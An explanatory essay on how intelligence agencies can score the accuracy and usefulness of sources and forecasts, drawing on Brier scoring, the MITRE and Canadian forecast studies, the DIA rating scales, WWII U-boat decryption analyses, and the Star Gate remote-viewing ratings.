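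Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest ways to prevent this without changing the published text. An agency could assign each word a standard number, or analysts could record their own number in a database when they submit the report. The agency could also check only the order of the words, by seeing whether events called "very likely" happen more often than those called "likely". The last option needs no agreement on numbers, but it can't produce a Brier score.

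The squaring gives analysts a reason to be honest. If an analyst believes that an event has probability p and states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of q doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when she states what she believes. If she believes 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 0.7 and a worse score of 0.25 for exaggerating to 0.9. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

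An agency that scored its analysts on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the more obvious measure, would teach them to overstate their confidence. An analyst who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects an average distance of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if she reports 1.

### Matching a vague report against decoys

Some reports are too vague to split into claims that anyone could resolve. Suppose a source says only that he senses "a large structure, something heavy inside, movement after dark". A lenient judge who knew about the warehouse would probably mark all of this correct.

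Blind matching tests the report as a whole. The evaluator gives a judge the report and descriptions of five places, the true target and four decoys, and the judge picks the best match. If the report contains no information about the target, the judge still has a one in five chance of picking it, so a single success means little. Over ten reports, each with a fresh set of places, chance alone would produce two successes on average, and five or more only about 3 per cent of the time. Experimenters have used this method to test remote viewing, the claimed ability to describe hidden places by psychic means.

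The method automatically discounts trivial claims, because "there is water nearby" can't help a judge choose among five places that all have water. But it works only if the decoys come from the same pool as the target. If the target is a port warehouse and the decoys are mountain radar stations, the word "water" is enough to identify the target. The evaluator should also pick the target at random from the five. Otherwise, a source who guesses that agencies mostly ask about military sites will beat the 20 per cent expected by chance without knowing anything about the target. Dates, file names or a well-thumbed photograph can also reveal the target to the judge.

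A successful match shows that the report contains some information about the target, but not which statements are true. A report that accurately described the warehouse's guards and river but contained a fabricated claim about missile parts could still be matched to the correct target every time.

### Scoring forecasts written in loose language

Published forecasts usually fall between these extremes. Their claims are identifiable but worded as loosely as the American one about a "major driver of violence" in Iraq.

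Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, developed a method for such cases. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) applies it to the ten documents from their 2010 study and four more from Stratfor and Jane's.

The researchers first extracted every unconditional forecast, keeping close to the original wording even where it was vague. As with the Iraq claim, readers inferred the probabilities, and other people who had seen neither the probabilities nor the documents judged the outcomes. The judges could answer true, false, leaning true, leaning false, or don't know. The researchers settled disagreements between judges by majority, averaged the readers' probabilities, and scored the averages like any other numerical forecasts.

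Of the 237 events, 187 received a verdict. The documents turned out to be fairly well calibrated.

| Average probability the readers inferred | Events | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 per cent | 24 | 6 (25 per cent) |
| 40 to 60 per cent | 43 | 17 (40 per cent) |
| 70 per cent | 29 | 17 (59 per cent) |
| 80 per cent | 34 | 29 (85 per cent) |
| 90 per cent | 51 | 41 (80 per cent) |
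| 100 per cent | 6 | 5 (83 per cent) |

Averaged across probability levels, the gap between the forecast probability and the share of events that happened was 11 percentage points. Yet the average distance between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) was 0.356, which looks poor given that always forecasting 50 per cent would give 0.5. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of topics. Short documents for policymakers leave out the obvious and describe what their writers think will probably happen, so 61 per cent of the forecasts fell between 70 and 90 per cent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of 75 per cent would average a distance of 0.375. This explanation is convincing, and it means that error scores from published documents depend as much on what the writers chose to discuss as on their skill.

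Judging the outcomes was a weaker part of the method. When two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. If each is right with the same probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 79 per cent when a is about 88 per cent. Mistakes at that rate generally make good forecasts look worse. For example, if 75 per cent of events happened and the judges are right 90 per cent of the time, they will record only 70 per cent as having happened. Correcting for such errors raised the figure for the 90 per cent forecasts from 80 to 84 per cent.

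The correction depends on the judges' errors being independent. Two judges who read the same mistaken news story would agree and both be wrong. A judge who tended to answer "true" when unsure would also have made the documents look more accurate, because most of the listed events were ones the authors expected.

Another worry is that most readers inferred the probabilities years later, when they might have known the outcomes. But readers scored three of the Stratfor documents before the forecast period had ended. Calibration for these was about as good as for the comparable older ones, with average gaps of 13 and 15 points, so hindsight probably didn't produce the main result.

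This method answers some of the objections that Lehner and colleagues had heard from analysts. One was that vague forecasts commit their authors to nothing. However, evaluators can measure how much a vague forecast conveys by checking how closely several readers agree on the probabilities they infer from it. Another was that nobody ever knows the ground truth for certain. The researchers reply that when evaluators score many forecasts, the ground truth can contain errors as long as they don't favour one side, which is why they kept the judges blind.

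Analysts also objected that scoring would penalize useful warnings, which have to come early, before the event is probable. But a warning that gives an event a "small chance" is well calibrated if most such events never happen, and it lowers its author's score only slightly, as long as she doesn't inflate the chance to get attention.

Some analysts wanted agencies to review the reasoning behind claims instead of scoring them. Lehner and colleagues recommend this for a single failed forecast, but they doubt that reviews alone can teach an agency which methods work, because experts are poor judges of their own record. In one study they cite, doctors who were 80 per cent sure of a diagnosis of pneumonia were right about 18 per cent of the time. Lehner and colleagues expected intelligence analysts to be similarly overconfident, and were surprised to find the documents only slightly so. This supports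 scoring, since without it they would have continued to judge the analysts too harshly.

### The Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes had better material in their 2014 study, because the analysts had attached numbers to their own forecasts. The 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. They put the numbers in internal versions of their reports, and the finished versions contained only words. Two outside experts coded the outcomes. They coded separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both coded, and they agreed on 90 per cent of those. Mandel and Barnes don't mention hiding the analysts' probabilities from the experts, so the coding may have been less strict than MITRE's.

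Of the 1,514 forecasts scored, 94 per cent gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. The forecasts also showed very good discrimination between events that happened and events that didn't. In a randomly chosen pair with one event of each kind, there was a 94 per cent chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened. This chance was 95 per cent for senior analysts and 91 per cent for junior ones.

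The average Brier score was 0.074, which the researchers break into three parts:

Average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that didn't. A forecaster who gave every event the overall frequency as its probability would get this score. To calculate the other parts, the researchers group the forecasts by stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and its stated probability. The analysts' discrimination equalled 76 per cent of the uncertainty. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the best forecasters' discrimination equalled about 20 per cent.

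The analysts were mainly too cautious. Mandel noted in Policy Options that it is hard for people who are usually right to be overconfident. The analysts were more cautious on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct much of this caution afterwards by moving each forecast further from 50 per cent, for example from 75 to 90 per cent and from 90 to 100, which reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But they chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do less well on new ones. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying it.

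In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubt that the Canadian analysts were better than Tetlock's experts. The experts had often forecast five years or more ahead, whereas 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The coders had classed 55 per cent as "harder", but only in hindsight and relative to the rest of the set.

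In their 2017 follow-up, Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy topics explained the results. This time they coded forecasts from verbal probabilities, and those they could code again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The headline "key judgments" did as well as other forecasts. This is reasonable evidence that analysts didn't earn their scores on trivial side issues, but it doesn't show how difficult Canada's questions were compared with anyone else's.

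Most intelligence organisations still did not systematically track their accuracy when Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so few other agencies could be included in the comparison.

### When accuracy scores mislead

Friedman and Zeckhauser want agencies to score accuracy, but they warn against using the scores to compare analysts whose questions differ in difficulty. The best possible forecast for a fair coin is 50 per cent, which gives an average Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The best possible forecast that the top card of a shuffled deck will be an ace is 1 in 13, which gives an average score of about 0.071. (They give 0.077, which is the probability of an ace, not the score.) Both forecasters have done as well as anyone could, but the second one's score looks more than three times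 better.

A similar case appears in the MITRE data, where Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan had an average error of 0.099 and the American estimate on Iraq had 0.486. Of the 16 Sudan events that received a verdict, 14 did not happen, and readers had interpreted the forecast as giving those 14 an average probability of 7.5 per cent. The error scores can't show whether Stratfor's analysts were more skilled or the Sudan forecast included more events that were clearly not going to happen.

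Dividing by the uncertainty, as Mandel and Barnes do, adjusts for how often events happen but not for how predictable they are. A coin lands heads half the time, and a streetlight is on for about half of each day, but only the light is easy to forecast. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest asking independent raters to sort questions by predictability in advance. Tetlock and Mellers also want raters to do this beforehand, but point out that it amounts to asking people to predict unpredictability.

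A better solution is to give forecasters the same questions. Stastny and Lehner took 99 questions from 41 American intelligence reports and posted them on an internal prediction market. Several hundred regular participants from intelligence agencies used points to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the share price served as a probability. Experienced analysts inferred the probabilities the reports implied, much as in the earlier MITRE study. The market's average error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416.

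The market had later information, but when the readers took recent events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394, which left most of the gap. A bigger difficulty is that readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their probabilities differed by 50 points or more. Some of the reports' error may therefore be noise from the readers' interpretations, although it is also a flaw in the reports if experienced analysts can't interpret them consistently.

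Both the market and the reports were poorly calibrated, mostly because they overestimated how likely events were. Judging from the calibration figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who had answered "no" to every question with complete certainty would have had an average error of 0.18, lower than either the market or the reports. Nobody could have known in advance that so few events would happen, and the plain error measure favours such overconfidence. Still, the example shows that ranking two forecasters reveals little about whether either is good.

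The rate may be low because the questions came from passages warning about things that seldom happen. Precise wording could also have lowered it, since 100 deaths within a week is a rarer event than "widespread violence". But the reports did no better on the 28 questions that kept their loose wording (0.427, against 0.412 for the precise ones).

Friedman and Zeckhauser also caution that accuracy is only one part of quality. The Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a missed attack equally if the probabilities were equally far from the outcomes. An analyst could therefore have an excellent average score but miss the one war that mattered, and Tetlock and Mellers note that she shouldn't expect public admiration for such a record. Agencies can reduce this problem by recording each forecast's priority in advance and giving more weight to the important ones. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this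 weighting to baseball's slugging percentage, in which home runs count for more than singles.

Their warnings are sound reasons to avoid careless comparisons, but scoring is still useful. An agency can learn from its scores whether this year's forecasts on a region are better than last year's on similar questions.

### When evaluators score only the easy claims

Comparing similar claims with each other doesn't help with claims that are never scored. Suppose a source makes 100 claims. Sixty are about guards and trucks, and 54 of these are true. The other 40 are about hidden contents and intentions, and 12 of these are true. His overall precision is 66 per cent. An evaluator who can check only the claims about guards and trucks will measure it as 90 per cent, and checking more claims of that kind won't reduce the error.

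In the Canadian study, Mandel and Barnes scored only 39 per cent of 3,881 judgments. They left out explanations of events, which made up about a quarter of the total, and conditional forecasts ("if X, then Y"), which made up another 15 per cent. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, they left out 372 that used words such as "could", which were too vague to express as a number, 381 that had numbers but no clear outcome, and 48 for other reasons.

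To see whether this mattered, they put the unclear cases back in, counting a partial occurrence as 0.75, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial non-occurrence as 0.25. The average Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090. Including the vaguely worded forecasts as 50 per cent predictions gave 0.097. These results are reassuring, but the test was lenient, because even a forecast made with complete certainty can't score worse than 0.25 when the outcome counts as 0.5. If all 381 unclear forecasts had been wrong, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent would have fallen from 94 to about 75 per cent. The true share is almost certainly much nearer 94, but we can't tell how near from the published score.

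Friedman and Zeckhauser don't think such gaps are a reason to stop scoring. Baseball teams measure batting even though fielding is harder to measure, and hospitals count deaths even though they can't measure every aspect of care. This is a good defence as long as nobody treats batting as a measure of the whole player. An evaluator can guard against that mistake by reporting what share of each kind of claim she could check.

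She can also use her most demanding checks on a random sample of the hard claims. If she investigates 10 of the 40 claims about contents and intentions and finds 3 true, she can estimate the source's overall precision as 0.6 × 90 per cent + 0.4 × 30 per cent, which is 66 per cent. A sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error, but it is better than assuming that the hard claims are as reliable as the easy ones. If she cannot check even a sample, she can only grade the reasoning.

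Scoring can also change what people write. An analyst who knows that only precise claims count may be precise about the trucks and vague about the missiles, which would raise her score but make her reports less informative. Treating vague forecasts as 50 per cent predictions, as Mandel and Barnes did in their check, removes much of this temptation because each one then scores 0.25 whatever happens.

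## Judging usefulness apart from accuracy

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a report was useful to the person who received it. If a satellite photograph already on file shows the guards at the warehouse, the driver's claim that the warehouse is guarded is true but gives the analyst no new information. In the original version of the story, the shipment forecast was also right, because the goods left on 20 March, but a navy that received it on 21 March could not have acted on it. The claim about missile parts still had only a 50 per cent chance of being true after the driver's report, yet a minister might sensibly have ordered a search because of it. A single grade for "quality" would hide these differences, so evaluators need separate scales for accuracy and usefulness.

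### The Defense Intelligence Agency's scales

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) set out two such scales in its manual DIAM 58-13. *Star Gate Operational Tasking and Evaluation* reproduces them in a review of a Pentagon programme whose military users rated its reports on both. The accuracy scale has six possible answers to the question of whether the information is accurate.

| Score | Answer |
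|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (true) |
| 2 | May be true |
| 3 | Possibly true |
| 4 | No |
| 5 | Possibly not true |
| 6 | Unsure |

These answers are out of order. Lower scores are meant to be better, but "no" scores better than "possibly not true" and "unsure", even though both of those answers allow that the report may contain something accurate. This makes averages hard to interpret. If one rater answers "no" and another answers "unsure", their average is 5, or "possibly not true", which neither rater chose. Evaluators who want to use averages should put "no" last and count the "unsure" answers separately.

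The scale's wording is also unclear. Few raters could explain the difference between "may be true" and "possibly true", and the scale doesn't specify how much of a report must be accurate to earn a given answer. A rater who knew that four of the warehouse report's five decided claims were true could reasonably choose any of the first three answers.

The value scale has five grades, and the manual defines each one. The definitions below are condensed.

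| Score | Grade | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major significance | Will alter or significantly influence national policy, perceptions or analysis, or gave unique or timely warning of a major foreign action |
| 2 | High value | The best report so far, or the first, on an important topic, but without a significant effect on policy or analysis |
| 3 | Of value | Supplements, updates, confirms or helps to interpret existing information |
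| 4 | Low value | Late, poor or thin, but met some of the user's needs |
| 5 | No value | Provided nothing worthwhile, or was of no utility, erroneous or misleading |

The lowest value grade includes the word "erroneous", so a false report is marked down for both accuracy and value, and the two scales overlap. If an agency found a strong correlation between its accuracy and value ratings, it could not conclude that users benefit more from accurate reports, because the definitions alone would produce some of the correlation.

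The DIA's wording has a respectable defence. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Sherman Kent, who helped shape American intelligence analysis, considered analysis useless if it was inaccurate, late or irrelevant. A user gains nothing from a report he knows to be false. But when he has to act, he usually doesn't know whether the report is false, and it may still be good enough to justify acting.

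### What a report is worth to a decision

The expected value of information measures how useful a source is. It is the average result a user can expect from making the best decision after hearing from the source, minus the average result he can expect from making the best decision without it. The first average covers everything the source might say, including nothing.

Suppose the user loses 10 by searching the warehouse and gains 30 if he finds missile parts there, in whatever units he prefers. Before the driver reports, the probability of missile parts is 0.2. A search would gain 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average and lose 10, so the user doesn't search and his result is 0. A report of missile parts raises the probability to 0.5, as calculated earlier with Bayes' rule. A search is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 on average, so the user orders one.

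The 5 is what the search is worth once such a report has arrived. The agency, however, has to decide whether to pay the driver before it knows what he will say. The probability that he reports missile parts is 0.32. If he doesn't report any, the probability that they are there falls to about 0.06, and the user still doesn't search. Access to the driver is therefore worth:

0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 0 = 1.6

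Counting the outcomes at 100 similar warehouses gives the same answer. The driver reports missile parts at 32 of them, so the searches cost 320. Sixteen of the searches succeed and gain 480 in total. The profit is 160, or 1.6 per warehouse, so the agency should pay the driver no more than 1.6 per warehouse. A source who was never wrong would be worth 4 per warehouse, because he would send the user only to the 20 warehouses that hold missile parts.

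Of the driver's 32 reports of missile parts, 16 lead to a wasted search. Under the DIA's definitions, a rater who waited for the results would have to mark all 16 as having "no value". But the user was right to act on them, because he could not tell them apart from the 16 true ones.

A report can also change what a user believes without helping him decide. If the driver carelessly calls any long metal part a missile part, his report raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.25. A search would then be worth 0.25 × 30 − 10 = −2.5, so the user would stay at home with or without the report. The report could still become useful if a second source raised the probability further.

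The value also depends on the user. A user who gained 100 instead of 30 from finding missile parts would search every warehouse even without the driver, for an average result of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. With the original driver's help, he would search only the 32 warehouses the driver named, for an average result of 12.8. The driver would now be worth 2.8, all of it from letting the user skip the other 68 warehouses.

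The claim that the warehouse is guarded is useless to all of these users. The satellite photograph has already shown the guards, so the users would plan the same search without the driver's claim. An evaluator using the DIA's scale could still give the claim a 3 because it "confirms" information on file. Confirmation deserves credit when the earlier evidence was doubtful enough that a different answer could have changed a decision, but the photograph left no such doubt.

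### Measuring what intelligence changed

In practice, users of intelligence seldom write down their probabilities and payoffs. Military analysts have instead used records of operations to compare what commanders achieved when they had intelligence and when they did not.

One of the clearest cases comes from the Second World War, when German codebreakers read some of the Allies' radio messages about convoys. *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954) used the German submarine command's captured war diary to estimate how much this helped the U-boats. It covered 266 convoys that crossed the North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943, when U-boats did not operate against these convoys. The diary mentioned usable decrypted intelligence on 39 of them. The U-boats found 23 of those 39 (59 per cent),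 compared with 68 of the other 227 (30 per cent).

These percentages depend partly on how many U-boats were at sea and how many convoys there were to find. Behrens therefore calculated a search rate, which is roughly the area that one U-boat effectively covered in a day:

Contacts = search rate × U-boat days × (average number of convoys in the area ÷ size of the area)

The search rate was 3,950 square miles a day against the 39 convoys and 1,900 against the others.

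Behrens then estimated what would have happened without the codebreakers. The U-boats spent 18,666 days at sea in an area of 3 million square miles, which held an average of 6.6 convoys at a time. Searching 1,900 square miles a day, they would have made 78 contacts instead of 91. Each contact with a convoy outside the group of 39 led to an average of 2.56 sinkings, so 78 contacts would have meant about 199 ships sunk. The U-boats actually sank 263, which suggests that the Allies lost about 64 more ships because of the codebreakers' intelligence.

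Only about half of those 64 come from the extra contacts. The rest come from the U-boats sinking more ships per contact when they had intelligence. They turned about 70 per cent of contacts into successful attacks with or without intelligence, but a successful attack sank an average of 5.6 ships with it and 3.6 without it. Behrens thought it reasonable to presume that good intelligence let the German commander get more boats into position.

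The estimate depends heavily on the search rate of 1,900. Behrens noted that this might be too low, because U-boats chasing the 39 convoys weren't free to look for others. He thought the true figure might be above 2,000, and at exactly 2,000 the number of sinkings attributed to the intelligence falls from 64 to 53. In the second half of 1942, when the Germans had little intelligence of this kind, the search rate was 2,500. Using that rate for the whole period gives 103 contacts and 263 sinkings, which is the number of ships actually sunk, so the intelligence would seem to have made no difference. This surely understates its effect, since Allied defences improved after 1942, but it shows how uncertain the estimate of 64 is.

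Another problem is that the German commander had chosen to pursue most of the 39 convoys, and he may have chosen those that were easiest to reach. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953), a fuller US Navy study, also drew on the weekly reports of the German codebreakers. It counted 98 convoys on which the Germans had good intelligence, whether they used it or not. The search rate against these was 2,850 square miles a day, compared with 1,750 for the rest, so intelligence raised the rate by about two-thirds instead of doubling it. The rate was 4,450 for the 28 convoys that the commander singled out and 2,050 for the other 70, which is only a little better than with no intelligence. This roughly fits the warehouse example, since information that doesn't change anyone's decision should have little effect.

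A simple comparison between periods would have been misleading. The share of convoys on which the diary recorded usable intelligence rose from 3 per cent in late 1942 to 27 per cent in early 1943, but the overall search rate fell from 2,650 to 2,050. Behrens points out that over the same months the Allies spread out their routes and flew more patrols, and that the weather was bad. The U-boats also couldn't pursue every convoy they knew about. In May 1943, 40 U-boats, nearly the whole North Atlantic force, chased a single convoy.

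The Allies were reading German messages too. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, finds that U-boats sank 80 per cent fewer Allied ships in the days after reporting their positions. He also studies how acting on secret information can expose its source, which the warehouse example leaves out. If a search would reveal the driver to Colonel Tarn, the user should subtract the value of the driver's future reports from the 5 he expects to gain.

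Whitlock and Strickland, in *Assessing the Value of Intelligence*, describe similar work for the Pentagon in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2007 their team compared 13 kinds of intelligence with the records of 2,500 special forces raids in Iraq. They drew a circle of 100 metres around each reported location and each raid's objective, checked which circles overlapped, and tried circles of up to 500 metres to see whether the results changed. Video from aircraft contributed the most at every stage, even in first finding the target. Radar that tracks moving vehicles contributed only modestly, although the Pentagon's strategy relied on it. Later work helped explain why, showing that when radar operators asked for another sensor to check a suspicious track, it confirmed the suspicion only 10 per cent of the time.

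An overlap doesn't prove that a sensor led anyone to the target. Operators point cameras at places that already interest them, so video could overlap with a raid even if an informant had supplied the address. The team tried to address this by checking which sources tended to identify a target first. Outsiders can't check the results because the underlying assessments are classified. Whitlock and Strickland also created the method and sold it as consultants.

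Such studies take a lot of data and effort. *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence* (Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues) proposed an approach for the US Air Force because the service still had no consistent, quantitative way to value what its aircraft collected.

### Who should rate, and when

Agencies therefore mostly rely on readers' ratings. The Program Assessment Office's *DoD's Intelligence Report Evaluation Program* (1980) reviewed the Pentagon's system for collecting them. Analysts were supposed to rate about a fifth of all reports from human sources. They could rate a report's value as high, moderate, low or none, or answer that they could not judge. The system produced plenty of ratings, but they weren't a random sample, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. That margin would be only about 2 percentage points if, for example, 70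 per cent of 2,000 ratings were "moderate".

Some reports were rated automatically, but collectors and analysts chose many of the others for rating. Analysts tended to choose reports that were especially good or bad, and they often slanted their choices to keep down the number rated as having little or no value. An earlier review of the Army's secret human sources had found many high ratings that seemed unwarranted on closer examination. Most of the raters were mid-level analysts, yet the Pentagon used their ratings to describe what reports were worth to policymakers and senior analysts, who seemed to value them differently. More ratings of the same kind would not have fixed these problems. The Program Assessment Office recommended requiring ratings for a random sample of about 10 per cent of all reports and leaving volunteered ratings out of the statistics.

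An agency that picks reports to rate at random still has to choose who rates them. An analyst can judge whether a report added to what was on file, but only the person who had to decide about the search can say whether the report changed that decision. That person may still be a poor judge of how much a source contributes overall. In a survey that Whitlock and Strickland describe, specialists who worked with the radar data judged its usefulness more realistically than the managers who requested it. It seems best for the person who made the decision to record what he did and why, and for someone with access to the operational records to work out how much credit the source deserves.

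Hindsight can distort a rating of usefulness, so timing matters. A user who rates the driver's report after the inspectors find pumps will probably call it worthless, even though he was right to search. An agency can avoid this by asking about usefulness when the user makes his decision and about accuracy once the facts are known. It can ask the user again later about effects that took time to appear.

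### Reports that please their readers

A common objection to users' ratings is that people rate reports highly when they like what they say. A minister who has argued for months that the port is hiding missiles will probably prefer a report of missile parts to a report of pumps, even if the report of pumps is more useful for his decision. The DIA's scale makes it easier for him to rate the report he prefers highly, because a report that merely confirms what he thinks can count as "of value".

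The Pentagon's unwarranted high ratings fit this objection but don't prove it, since analysts may have wanted to encourage their collectors. Iraq offers better evidence that people can be satisfied with intelligence that is of little use. Whitlock and Strickland write that aerial video occasionally caught an insurgent planting a bomb, and the footage made a captivating success story. But soldiers and other people on the ground found the overwhelming majority of the bombs that were cleared, and the video made almost no difference. Commanders were probably impressed by a vivid success rather than flattered, but either reaction could inflate a rating.

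One remedy is to delay the rating by a few weeks. The user's first enthusiasm may have faded by then, and he can see whether anyone acted on the report. But the delay also gives him time to learn whether the report was true, so it works best if he wrote down what he thought of the report when he first read it.

A record of the decision is more useful. Before opening the report, the user writes down how likely he thinks it is that the warehouse holds missile parts and what he plans to do, and he does the same after reading it. If his probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and he decides on a search he hadn't planned, he has a good reason to rate the report highly. If he had planned to search all along and his probability hardly moved, a high rating suggests that he is rewarding the report for agreeing with him. An agency could test the objection by checking how many of its highest ratings went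 to reports that changed neither the user's probability nor his plan.

Such records miss the value of reports that add to an analyst's general knowledge and affect a decision only years later. A form attached to a report can't record what a source contributes by staying silent, which was all of the driver's value when missile parts were worth 100. A user could also claim a change of mind to please the agency, though his orders would usually show whether he had acted on it.

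The remaining proposal is to hide the source from the raters, as evaluators should already do with the judges who score accuracy. *Evaluations*, a declassified covering letter, instead described the sources to raters. It advised caution because the sources were unconfirmed, but called them "totally new and potentially valuable" and explained that the ratings would be used to assess a new collection technique. A rater who read this could easily have felt that a low score would be unhelpful.

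When the source is hidden, a rater can't judge whether the driver's claim is likely to be true. The agency can have someone else assess the source and give the rater only the result, such as "50 per cent". The rater then says what he would do with a claim of that strength. Sometimes the content will reveal the source anyway. An agency could find out how much the source's name affects ratings by giving the same reports to two randomly chosen groups of raters and naming the source to only one of them.

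## A test case: remote-viewing reports rated for accuracy and value

Star Gate was the Pentagon programme whose users filled in the DIA's two scales. Its sources were remote viewers, who claimed to describe distant places, people and objects by psychic means. Mörck, in *The Star Gate Archives*, traces the government's interest to worries about Soviet research and to a 1972 meeting between the physicist Russell Targ and Christopher Green of the CIA. The CIA ran a programme from that year until 1977. The DIA became directly involved in about 1985 and was still running Star Gate in 1995, when the CIA, at Congress's request, was considering taking it over.

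Evaluators could judge remote viewers only by their record and the content of their reports. With an ordinary source, such as a driver who describes what is in a crate, an officer can also ask how he saw inside it, but nobody knew how a remote viewer might get access to anything.

The CIA told its outside reviewers to consider separately whether remote viewing exists and whether the users' ratings could show that the reports were useful. These are different questions because a genuine psychic might supply nothing an analyst could use, and a fraud who followed the news might supply something helpful.

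### One task from request to rating

On 18 July 1994 a viewer with the source number 079 received project 94-252-0. The request on the *Tasking Sheet* (1994) was "Access and describe target", and the answer was due by four that afternoon. The staff kept such requests vague to avoid suggesting the answer, but told viewers which organisation was asking.

The viewer's answer, in *Session Information* (1994), described an older, dark-haired man who was intelligent, physically strong, married and secretive. He was a leader, and a younger person was helping him. He might belong to the military or work for a military association, and might have a background in psychology. He might soon face a struggle, and things might not end well for him.

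The next day the Defense Intelligence Agency sent the results and a rating form to Joint Task Force Five, a counter-drug command in California, with a covering letter titled *Star Gate Project (94-252-0)* (1994). *Star Gate Operational Tasking and Evaluation* lists two pairs of scores for this task. One viewer, probably 079, got a 2 for accuracy ("may be true") and a 3 for value ("of value"). The other got a 4 for accuracy ("no") and a 4 for value ("low value").

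The better scores are hard to interpret. Viewer 079 made about a dozen statements, four of them hedged with "may", and a reader cannot tell from the score of 2 which statements the rater had checked or how many were right. A counter-drug command is probably interested in many people who fit the description of a secretive older man with younger helpers.

Two weeks later the staff issued a follow-on *Tasking Sheet* (1994), again asking viewers to describe the target and adding a string of numbers labelled as coordinates. The table's entry for that date lists two viewers, each rated 3 for accuracy and 5 for value. If the entry is for the same task, the user judged both new answers possibly true but of no value.

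### The scores

The programme had received more than 200 tasks since 1986, and by 1 May 1995 five organisations had rated the answers to 40 of them. Three viewers, all full-time government employees, had written the answers, though not every viewer worked on every task. The organisations gave 100 value scores but only 99 accuracy scores, because Organisation B rated one answer for value only.

Of the accuracy scores, 55 were 2 or 3 ("may be true" or "possibly true") and 13 were 1. Of the value scores, 80 were 3 or 4, 11 were 2 and none was 1. (Counting the table's rows gives 78 rather than 80 and 12 rather than 11, which makes no practical difference.) Only eight accuracy scores were "no". Either the raters seldom had the evidence to reject an answer, or the answers were seldom definite enough to reject.

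The surviving scan of the table is poor, so the averages below come from dividing its sums by the number of scores. Lower numbers are better.

| Organisation | Tasks | Average accuracy | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 33/14 = 2.4 | 40/14 = 2.9 |
| B | 7 | 57/14 = 4.1 | 60/15 = 4.0 |
| C | 19 | 140/48 = 2.9 | 169/48 = 3.5 |
| D | 5 | 27/14 = 1.9 | 45/14 = 3.2 |
| E | 4 | 39/9 = 4.3 | 34/9 = 3.8 |

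The scan shows Organisation A's total for value as 44, but the three viewers' sums add up to 40, which fits the printed average.

The organisations' average accuracy scores ranged from 1.9 to 4.3, while the three viewers' averages were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The scores therefore depended far more on who asked and who rated than on who did the viewing. That would be odd if the scores mainly measured psychic skill, unless all three viewers were equally skilled.

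The table shows only one task whose answers were scored twice. Someone in Organisation D, probably a new rater, scored them again many months after the first rating. The three accuracy scores changed from 3, 2 and 1 to 1, 2 and 2, and the value scores from 3, 2 and 4 to 3, 3 and 4. The two ratings matched on one of the three accuracy scores and two of the three value scores, which is far too little evidence to establish how consistent the raters were. The table also counts the repeat as a separate task, so the 40 tasks include only 39 sets of answers.

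The reviewer who compiled the summary thought the raters understood value better than accuracy, because the value scores were less spread out (a standard deviation of 0.8, against 1.4). But raters who disagreed about every report would also produce a small spread if they all gave middling marks, and the value scale is a point shorter. The reviewer also wrote that an answer's value score was only rarely as good as its accuracy score, but it was equal or better in 46 of the table's 99 pairs. This comparison means little anyway, because a 3 on one scale doesn't correspond to a 3 on the other.

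### What distorted the scores

Organisation A wanted to know whether viewers could help find someone who was lost without a radio. Its staff visited sites as "beacons", and the viewers tried to describe what each beacon was seeing. The beacon then rated the answers. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) reproduces part of one exchange. A viewer described a crowded site where casually dressed, serious-looking people walked down a narrow ramp. The viewer also described many animals sitting outside and, in one isolated area, small structures among low green hills.

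The site was a prison. The rater wrote that prisoners were moving between buildings, that prison dress counts as casual and that one prisoner did look serious. There were few animals, but a prisoner was feeding a cat. The answer got a 1 for accuracy and a 2 for value, although the quoted passage mentions no prison, guards, cells or fence. Someone searching for a missing person could hardly have used the passage to identify a prison. The four raters from Organisation A later agreed that a rater who didn't know the site would have given lower scores.

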